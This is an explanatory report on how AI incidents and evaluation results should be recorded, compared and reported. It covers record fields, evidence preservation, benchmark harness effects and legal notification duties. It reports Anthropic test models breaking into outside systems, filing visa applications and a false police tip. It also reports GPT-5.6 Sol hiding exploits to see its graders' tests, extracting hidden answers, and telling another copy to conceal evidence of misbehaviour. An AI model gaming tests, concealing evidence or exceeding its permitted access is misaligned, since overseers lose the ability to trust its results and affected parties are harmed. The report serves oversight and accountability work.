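The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's part was clear, such as the espionage. It was harder to apply to harms that accumulated. Users of the Grok image generator made sexualised pictures of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, but a single picture might have scored only level 2 or 3. Psychological harm among chatbot users had no single starting event. The flowchart led to escalation in both cases only because it allowed assessors to group the individual harms.

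Even then, the severity scale fitted badly. It had no adequate description of distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine categories. Since the severity step requires level 4, the decision to escalate seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. A network can limit this problem by recording each type of harm separately, so that analysts can rescore the event when they have a better scale.

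The other difficulty was that different companies held the data. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions. Nobody can combine these figures into an industry rate, because OpenAI counted users, Anthropic counted interactions, and the problems they looked for only partly overlapped.

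Developers can often see a dangerous exchange without learning what happened afterwards, while the people who see the harm may not know that AI was involved. Pooling the developers' data would help but would not reveal everything. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered one group of Russian influence campaigns in the study, and Gomez and colleagues concluded that even perfect visibility across AI companies would not have revealed them.

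One proposal for continuing harms is to watch for an unusual change in the rate instead of treating each case as a new event. Banks already do this with fraud losses. Doing the same for AI would require developers to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously, whereas their current figures come from occasional studies.

Gomez and colleagues also examined the triggers in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, most of which require harm to have already happened. California's numerical thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The EU's wording is broader but harder to apply, because a developer cannot easily tell from its logs whether it has infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

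The ten cases are too few to show how often triggers fail. The people who designed the flowchart also applied it, so other assessors might have reached different answers. The study is more useful for its examples of harms that a plausible set of rules can miss.

### Near misses and less powerful models

Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports as of April 2026. GovAI, which wants such reports to be mandatory, also recommends finding ways to encourage candour and early reporting, according to Hoefer. An engineer who reports early usually knows what an agent did but not why. If the form requires a finished explanation, the engineer will either delay the report or guess, so it would be better to let reporters leave the cause blank and add it later.

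A network would also have to limit what counts as a near miss. A firewall may block thousands of an agent's requests in a day, and nobody would learn anything from most of them. One possible rule is to report events in which only luck or somebody else's safeguard prevented harm. The false tip in Philadelphia would qualify, because Anthropic's controls let it through and the website's spam filter stopped it.

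Another question is which models a scheme should cover. New York's RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, usually cannot see what other people's copies do. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to extend along the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model.

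The worm was a research demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Wider coverage would also require reports from small deployers that have nobody trained to write them. Still, the argument about open-weight models is strong, because a duty that applies only to their developers would miss most incidents. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting easier. For example, a small company could identify a downloaded model by its file name and checksum (a short code calculated from the file) and leave questions about the model's training to the developer.

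### The fields of a record

Anyone who reports an AI flaw to several companies has to repeat much of the work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that the companies collect different information and use incompatible categories of harm. A common form would let the reporter write one account and send it to all of them.

The form should have separate fields for when the agent acted, when somebody detected the action and when the operator reported it, so that readers can distinguish slow detection from slow reporting. Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip on 18 July. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), police said Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told them on 7 October. The operator therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to notify the police. Better monitoring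 might shorten the first delay, but the second depended on decisions by people who already knew about the tip.

The record then lists the developer, the operator, the exact model version and the harness. Permissions and instructions need separate fields, since an agent may be technically able to do something its operator has told it not to do. In Philadelphia, the agent could submit forms and had no explicit instruction not to. If it had disobeyed such an instruction, investigators would have more reason to look for a fault in the model.

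The reporter should describe the agent's actions in order, including any that a safeguard blocked. The record should also identify the affected party, perhaps by a code name in the shared copy, since Anthropic withheld some organisations' names at their request. The harm field should distinguish "none found" from "not yet checked".

An incident may have several causes. The Linux Foundation said SAFE's reviews would cover models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and suppliers. A form that allowed only one cause would encourage companies to report the least embarrassing one.

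Each statement also needs a source and a level of confidence, so that readers can separate observations from inferences. A server log can establish that a form arrived at a certain time, but not that the model thought the form was for practice. Gomez and colleagues note that researchers have already developed confidence labels for claims about causes in the AI Incident Database. A simple scale might use "high" for facts that logs or independent parties confirm, "medium" for one party's direct account, and "low" for an inference or a disputed claim.

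Anthropic's break-ins show why it is worth recording what a model did separately from the explanation for it. According to TechRadar, the company mainly blamed failures in the harness and in operations. A misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were offline. In a later investigation, Anthropic also identified "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness" in pursuing a task. These findings changed the best explanation for the models' actions, and editors could revise that part of a record without changing its account of the actions themselves.

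### Preserving the evidence

Engineers can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software by repeating the same steps, but this is less reliable with an AI agent. In November 2026 NIST published a report on a workshop it had run in May with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, one problem participants identified is that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard for investigators to reproduce.

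A short calculation shows the size of the problem. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is:

P(no failure) = (1 − p)^n

If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, an investigator who repeats the task 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000 runs. These figures assume that conditions stay the same, which is unlikely if the agent was using a live website. The logs from the original run may therefore be the only good evidence.

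Under the federal guidance, operators should therefore preserve enough to reconstruct what the agent did, including its reasoning traces (the intermediate text a model produces while working on a task), its tool calls and any actions the system rejected. They should also keep the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment and the network logs as far as an investigation needs them. SAFE's draft adds prompts, identities, permissions and credentials. The operator can keep the full evidence. A shared record need only identify what evidence exists and who holds it, and should never contain a working password.

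Tamper-evident logs help show that nobody has altered the evidence, but investigators must also be careful with what the agent wrote about itself. A TechRadar article advises companies to treat an agent's own account as a claim and compare it with logs from the systems it used. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. The federal agencies recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family.

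Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold part of the evidence, so participants in NIST's workshop recommended contracts that guarantee access to evidence and notice of incidents. Affected parties also have to keep their logs for long enough. A website that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none left from 18 July by the time Anthropic discovered the false tip. But logs may contain personal data that a company has a duty to delete, so it can't simply keep everything indefinitely. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their retention and deletion obligations before an incident happens.

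### A record of the visa applications

The public account of the visa applications filed by an Anthropic model combines separate statements. In its report of 9 October 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form after a practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic did not name the agency, but the State Department separately disclosed that one of the company's test models had filed 20 visa applications. Hoefer treats these as the same event. That is probably right, but the record should mark it as an inference.

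The dates are also uncertain. PJ Media places 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both batches in 2026. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* gives the months but no year. The harm is clearer, because a department spokesman says in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* that all the applications were incomplete and that officials did not process them.

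A record based on these accounts would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time of action | One application in May, 19 in August. Exact times: **blank** | State Department for the months, medium. Year of the August batch disputed, low |
| Time of detection | Late September 2026. Exact date: **blank** | White House statement covering several incidents, medium |
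| Time of report | 8 October 2026 to the State Department, 9 October to the White House task force | Officials' statements, medium |
| Developer and operator | Anthropic in both roles | Anthropic and the State Department, high |
| Model and version | Unreleased research model. Exact version: **blank** | Anthropic's report, if it describes the same event, low |
| Harness and permissions | Access to a live website. Other tools and limits: **blank** | Inferred from what the model did, medium |
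| Instructions | Fill in a practice form. Full wording: **blank** | Anthropic's report, if it describes the same event, low |
| Actions | Submitted 20 incomplete applications through a public form. Sequence of steps: **blank** | State Department, medium |
| Affected party | US State Department. Any real people named in the forms: **blank** | State Department, high for the department |
| Harm | No applications processed and no systems compromised. Staff time: **blank** | State Department, medium |
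| Cause | Practice form unavailable. Why the model continued on the real site: **blank** | Anthropic's report, if it describes the same event, low |
| Evidence held | Anthropic's test transcripts. Model weights, network logs and the department's server logs: **blank** | Anthropic's account of its transcript review, medium |

The disputed year greatly affects what other developers could learn. If the August batch dates from 2025, Anthropic took more than a year to find it. If it dates from 2026, the company found it within about two months, but nobody had acted on one application made in May, roughly three months before the other 19. PJ Media is a commentary site and HuffPost Greece relied on other outlets, so neither account settles the year, though the time stamps in Anthropic's transcripts probably would.

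It is also unclear whether this should be one record or several. Twenty records would make a single mistake look like a widespread problem if one faulty test had caused every submission. If the May and August applications came from different model versions or test set-ups, a single record would hide that the failure had recurred. The best solution would be to write a separate record for each test run, link the records, and state how many applications each run produced. The public account does not give the number of runs.

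## Recording an evaluation result so that others can use it

An evaluation score depends on how the evaluator ran the test as well as on the model. LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) trace the difference to the harness, the software used to run the test. The higher score came from HELM and the lower from lm-eval-harness. A reader who saw only the two scores might think they belonged to different models.

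### What changes a score

The record has to identify the exact model. A name like "GPT-4" can refer to several versions, and an evaluator who tests before release may receive a checkpoint (a version saved during training) that the public never uses. The record should also name the company that runs the model. The same model's abilities can differ between providers, for example because one has compressed it, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union.

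Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. A model that refuses every question in a hacking test may get the same score as one that knows nothing about hacking. The record should therefore state whether the safeguards were on and describe any jailbreaks the evaluator tried.

The record also needs to include the harness, the model's reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering), any limit on time or computing power, and the number of attempts allowed. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 30% with one attempt per task, and about 83% if the evaluator allowed five and counted any success. Five attempts may be the better test of a model that an attacker could use, since attackers can keep trying, but the single-attempt score would matter more to a customer who needs the right answer first time.

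Even the name of a measure can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it from the same Llama-2-7B predictions on one dataset and got 5.47 when they averaged over tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and 8.79 when they averaged over words.

The record should include the version of the task set, because maintainers sometimes correct a benchmark after publishing it. Evaluators should also note whether they adjusted the prompts on the same tasks used for the final score, since this can inflate it. The record should also show whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, because the developer has an interest in the result.

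### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long an agent can keep running.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

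An evaluator can count such attempts as failures, count them as successes, or discard them. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator discards the 20 attempts. In METR's test the choice had a much larger effect:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
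|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

After METR discarded the attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks. This helps explain why the interval in the second row is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

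If a shared record gave only the largest figure, Sol would seem far ahead of the earlier models that METR scored under its standard rule. The 11.3-hour estimate is the fairest one to compare with their scores, but it may be too low, because Sol cheated on some tasks that it might have been able to solve honestly.

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. A good record would include that warning, all three estimates, and the number of cheating attempts on each task, so that another analyst could apply a different rule. It would also keep the exact instructions, since METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

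### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules an agent has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes during a game but has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

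| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, which was maximum for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. Changing the harness adds 35.9 points when both tests use maximum effort and 45.1 points when both use high effort.

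In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much these features affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet when the company announced its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*, it claimed a 99.9% score without naming the harness alongside the score.

People then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, about an eightfold increase. The mismatched figures suggest a nearly thirteenfold increase.

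Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, but a customer may learn more from the adapter score about what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. ARC Prize says it will publish both scores and label them clearly. This should help if people copy the label along with the number.

The next table shows both results as records. "Blank" marks a detail missing from METR's post or ARC Prize's page, although ARC Prize also documents its methods in an open repository.

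| Field | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. Which one produced the estimates: **blank** | GPT-6 Astra. Exact identifier: **blank** |
| Safeguards | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Harness | METR's ReAct agent harness | Standard for 62.7%, Provider Adapter for 99.9% |
| Effort and budget | **Blank** | Maximum effort and $26,098 for 62.7%, high effort and $18,817 for 99.9% |
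| Attempts per task | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Task set | Time Horizon 1.1 | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set |
| Treatment of cheating | Three rules, with a result for each | **Blank** |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for two estimates, and a warning that none is robust | **Blank** |
| Who ran the test | METR, with access from OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement | ARC Prize |

### Shared formats and collections

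The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026 to put results from different sources into one format. By May it held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record includes who ran the test, the model and how they accessed it, the settings, the score and what the score means. An optional second file contains the individual questions and answers, or, for an agent, its messages and tool calls.

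Testing software already logs much of this information. Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, logs the task, dataset, model, software versions and settings, and can also store a trace of each attempt. Every Eval Ever has programs that automatically convert logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. Contributors can also enter results from papers and leaderboards, though these usually contain fewer details. Batzner and colleagues list Epoch AI's website among those that publish results from their own tests.

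A person who finds a score on a model's page may never look for the full record. The EvalEval Coalition therefore lets contributors post results to model pages on Hugging Face with a link back to the record, as its *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains. A reader could have used such a link to check the harness behind Astra's 99.9% score.

Matching results is harder than storing them. Even Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 most frequently tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each. Every Eval Ever gives each run its own random identifier and keeps apparent duplicates, so analysts have to decide which results belong together. For example, it keeps both of LLaMA's MMLU scores because each is a valid result from a different harness.

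The format matches individual questions by a hash, which is like a file's checksum but is computed from the question and its reference answer. The researchers needed this when they repeated some published HELM tests. One test asked models to match product descriptions, and its old and new versions each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but none of the questions were the same. An update to a common data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same instructions selected different products.

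*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used Every Eval Ever's data to measure how much information is missing from reported results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every result for agents lacked the evaluation plan and limits. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none.

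These figures cover only what reached the collection, and some evaluators may have published settings that nobody copied into it. Anyone relying on the collection would still lack those settings. The developers' figure of zero is especially surprising, since they should know their own settings best.

Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of scores, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not take into account.

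Better guidance may improve the records. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide and said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft in its own guide. The network tells evaluators to keep full logs and to mark which runs were only for debugging, but its guide does not cover tests of agents, the tests most relevant to recent incidents.

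### Comparing two evaluators' results

Suppose two evaluators each give the same model 200 tasks. The first reports that it solved 124 (62%) and the second reports 108 (54%). If they chose their tasks independently from the same large pool, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p is each success rate and n is the number of tasks. The difference is 8 points plus or minus 9.6, or from −1.6 to 17.6. This range includes zero, so the gap between the evaluators' scores could be due to chance. With 2,000 tasks each and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 11 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

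The evaluators can learn more from only 200 tasks if they used the same ones and share the result of each. Suppose their results differed on 24 tasks, with the model succeeding on 20 of these only for the first evaluator and on four only for the second. If only chance separated the tests, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to four would happen about once in 650 times. The totals are still 124 and 108, but the individual results strongly suggest that the evaluators ran the test differently.

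Some disagreement between runs is normal even with identical set-ups. If a model solves a task half the time, two single runs will give different results half the time. On one test of factual knowledge, Batzner and colleagues' repeat runs agreed with about 92% of the published scores, which is consistent with the randomness in the models' answers. Running each task several times helps evaluators separate this randomness from a real difference.

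The interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. According to a summary by Future Ethics, NIST's report on benchmark statistics (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its general accuracy. A claim about general accuracy has to allow for the choice of questions as well as randomness in the answers. The report proposes statistical models that can also estimate how difficult each question is.

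If chance is unlikely to explain the difference, the evaluators should compare their settings and then change one at a time. They may need detailed logs to find the cause. In another of Batzner and colleagues' repeated tests, the published scores for a model called Pythia were zero because its recorded answers were empty. Pythia had begun each answer with a new line, which the harness treated as the signal to stop. When the researchers ran the model through a different service, it gave usable answers.

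A record holder cannot avoid this work by applying a standard correction for each harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, switching from the CORE-Agent harness to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2% to 77.8% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's from 51.1% to 42.2%.

### Sharing sensitive results

Some of the most useful evidence is unsafe to publish. The transcript of a successful hacking test could serve as instructions for a real attack. Developers may also include published test questions in training data, and later models may then answer from memory. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

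But secrecy also makes errors harder to find, since outsiders cannot notice that a question is badly worded or that its official answer is wrong. One solution is tiered access, in which different people can read different parts of a record. A network might use three levels:

- **Public:** the score, its uncertainty, the model version and the test settings, with a note of what the evaluator has withheld and why.
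- **Members:** the result for each task, with codes in place of the questions, and a general description of any dangerous behaviour.
- **Restricted:** the questions and full transcripts, for the developer's security staff, a government testing institute or a second evaluator. Held-out questions might stay on the record holder's own computers, so that even the developer could not copy them.

Every Eval Ever's format would suit this arrangement because it already keeps scores and individual answers in separate files. The scores file can include a checksum for the answers file. If a network published the scores and restricted the answers, someone who later gained access to the answers could use the checksum to confirm that nobody had changed them.

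Members could use hashes to compare results on secret questions. With an ordinary hash, anyone who correctly guessed a question and its answer could calculate the same hash and confirm that the question was in the test. The record holder could prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation.

The public part of the record should also identify who had the power to withhold information. METR did this clearly in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, explaining that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post and that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR also said it had not changed its conclusions in response to the review. With these details, readers can decide how much weight to give the report even though they cannot see everything behind it.

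### Linking an evaluation to an incident

A version identifier links an evaluation to a later incident only if it appears in the same form in both records. Developers often put a date in the identifier, as in "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", but some identifiers, such as Google's "gemini-2.5-pro", have no date. A deployer may also request a model by a general name and let the provider choose the version, so the deployer should log the exact identifier returned with the response, if there is one. Every Eval Ever's converter for Inspect logs already checks for this identifier and can replace "gpt-4o-mini" with "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".

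Suppose the insurer from the earlier example had logged the exact version of the model that broke into the health statistics portal. The record holder could search for evaluations of that version and add their identifiers to the incident record. Investigators could then check whether the evaluators had given the model the same permissions as the insurer had.

Unreleased models need identifiers too. A developer could give each checkpoint a random code, which would reveal nothing about how the model worked, and use it both with evaluators and in incident reports. In the visa application case, readers could tell from the codes whether the May and August batches came from the same model.

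The records also need the date of the evaluation, because an evaluation run after an incident could not have given anyone advance warning. Every Eval Ever requires the record's creation date but makes the evaluation date optional. To link evaluations to incidents, a network would have to require both.

Evaluators can also use incident records to interpret their test results. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR considered these alongside its own tests and found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared them. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. If incident and evaluation records used the same identifiers, other evaluators could look for incidents that continued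 after test results improved.

A sound evaluation can miss a rare failure. If an agent never fails in 500 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a deployer should expect about 600 failures in 100,000 runs. If the record gives the number of test runs, investigators can judge whether the evaluation missed a failure because it looked for the wrong behaviour or because it had too few runs.

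## Notifying the affected parties, the authorities and the public

An organisation may not know that an AI agent has been inside its systems until the agent's operator says so. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three companies that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's security tests had not noticed. They had no reason to change passwords or check what the models had reached until Anthropic contacted them. An operator that finds an incident has to decide whom to tell, in what order and how soon, usually before its record of the incident is complete.

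### Four intervals

A complaint that a company "took months to report" an incident can refer to several different delays. A record should keep four intervals apart:

- **Action to detection:** from the agent's action until somebody at the operator notices it.
- **Detection to notice of the affected party:** until the operator tells the people whose systems, data or interests the event touched.
- **Detection to notice of an authority or record holder:** until a regulator, another government body or a shared network receives a report.
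- **Detection to publication:** until anyone can read about the event.

The last three intervals can run at the same time. An affected party waits for the first interval plus the second, so people may remain uninformed for months even if the company notifies them within a day of detection.

It can be hard to say when detection happened. Suppose an alarm goes off on 1 March, an engineer confirms on 8 March that an agent left its test environment, and the company's lawyers conclude on 15 March that the event is reportable. A 72-hour deadline could fall on 4, 11 or 18 March. If the 72 hours start with the lawyers' conclusion, a slow investigation delays the deadline. A record with all three dates would show how long each step took.

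Sometimes the affected party notices first and has to find the operator. The federal practices of October 2026 address this in a small way. National Law Review lists "inbound reporting channels" among the agencies' recommended preparations, meaning ways for outsiders to tell a company that its agent may be causing trouble.

### SAFE's proposed schedule

SAFE, the draft exchange from the Open Secure AI Alliance, has the most detailed schedule of any proposal for AI agents. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive together describe five steps:

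1. The member notifies affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. If there is a "credible" exposure of data, it notifies the exposed customers within 72 hours.
3. It sends SAFE an initial confidential report within four business days.
4. It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
5. It provides an update on remediation within 90 days.

If the insurance company from the earlier example were a member, it would first notify the government department whose health statistics portal its agent had entered. If the agent had also left policyholders' files on a public server, those policyholders would learn of this within 72 hours. SAFE's analysts would then receive their report, and the public would be informed last.

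The order makes sense because the people notified first can still limit the damage. The middle deadlines are further apart than they look. If an operator detects an exposure on a Thursday morning, the 72-hour deadline falls on Sunday and the four-business-day deadline falls on the following Wednesday.

The first and fourth steps are the weakest. The first, notifying the affected organisation "as soon as possible", has no deadline, so an operator that takes two weeks can say that earlier notice was impossible. The fourth, publication within 30 days, is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a company facing a lawsuit could cite the legal constraint to delay publication for years. A fixed deadline for notifying the affected organisation, such as seven days, would leave time to investigate and still prevent the longest delays.

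SAFE is still a proposal, and no company has to follow this schedule. The Linux Foundation says the scheme would respect members' existing legal and regulatory obligations, so its deadlines would apply in addition to any set by law.

### Legal duties to report

Two American states and the European Union have passed laws with reporting duties for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a general reporting duty, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies the deadlines. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy, has added its own demand.

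| Scheme | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | "Critical safety incident", mostly one that involves death, injury or catastrophic harm | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
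| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | State oversight office for AI | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, in force | "Serious incident", including serious harm to health, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
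| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Serious incidents, by type | The same authorities | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| Super Intelligence Force demand, October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | Federal officials, affected parties and the public | "Immediately" | None stated |

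New York's shorter deadline will not produce many more reports if the reporting trigger remains as narrow as California's. California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the agent break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so a developer could wait 15 days to report them to California, or never report them, without breaking this law.

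None of the three laws sets a deadline for telling the affected party. A developer could properly report an incident to the authorities in Sacramento or Brussels without telling the organisation whose systems its agent had entered. Other laws may require notice in some cases, such as state data breach laws when personal information leaks, but they would not cover a false police tip or a batch of unwanted forms.

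The laws also do little to inform the public about individual events. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only of anonymised and combined information. The summary could reveal a trend, but it would not help a company that needs to know this week whether its agent has the same flaw as one involved in a reported incident.

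### What the Super Intelligence Force ordered

The federal demand came in a statement that the Force issued on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures about the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text. The Force told all developers to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and work with affected parties to stop similar events, and called the process "not optional". It expected Anthropic in particular to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public".

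This covers three of the four intervals, including the notice to affected parties that the state and EU laws omit. But it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it, because, as Curi and colleagues point out, the statement described no enforcement mechanism or penalty. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but those commitments were voluntary. One of the Force's co-chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own investigative powers, though the statement did not invoke them.

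Officials seemed unsure how binding the demand was. On 17 October the Force's head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Most likely, the White House made a political demand first and began to design the rule afterwards.

At its first formal meeting, the Force gave that design work to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He has to create a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports a 120-day deadline for the Force's wider work. If the 120 days began when Trump established the Force on 4 October, its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027.

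Michael reported progress on national reporting standards at the 12 November meeting, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. As of early December, however, the Force does not appear to have published a form or a deadline more exact than "immediately". The dates that developers have since agreed with the White House concern oversight. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that they promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

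*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that disclose critical incidents. But its publisher, Emergent, sells app-building software, and other accounts of the November meeting mention legal protection only for operators of critical infrastructure.

Until the process exists, developers have to guess what "immediately" means. They might report every alarm, which could overwhelm officials with false ones, or they might wait until they are certain and risk being accused of delay. An exact deadline with a defined starting point would be easier to obey and enforce.

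### The false tip in Philadelphia

The dates in the Philadelphia case are unusually complete because the police and Anthropic both gave accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, it filled in a form about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

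| Event | Date | Days since the action | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model submits the tip | 18 July | 0 | |
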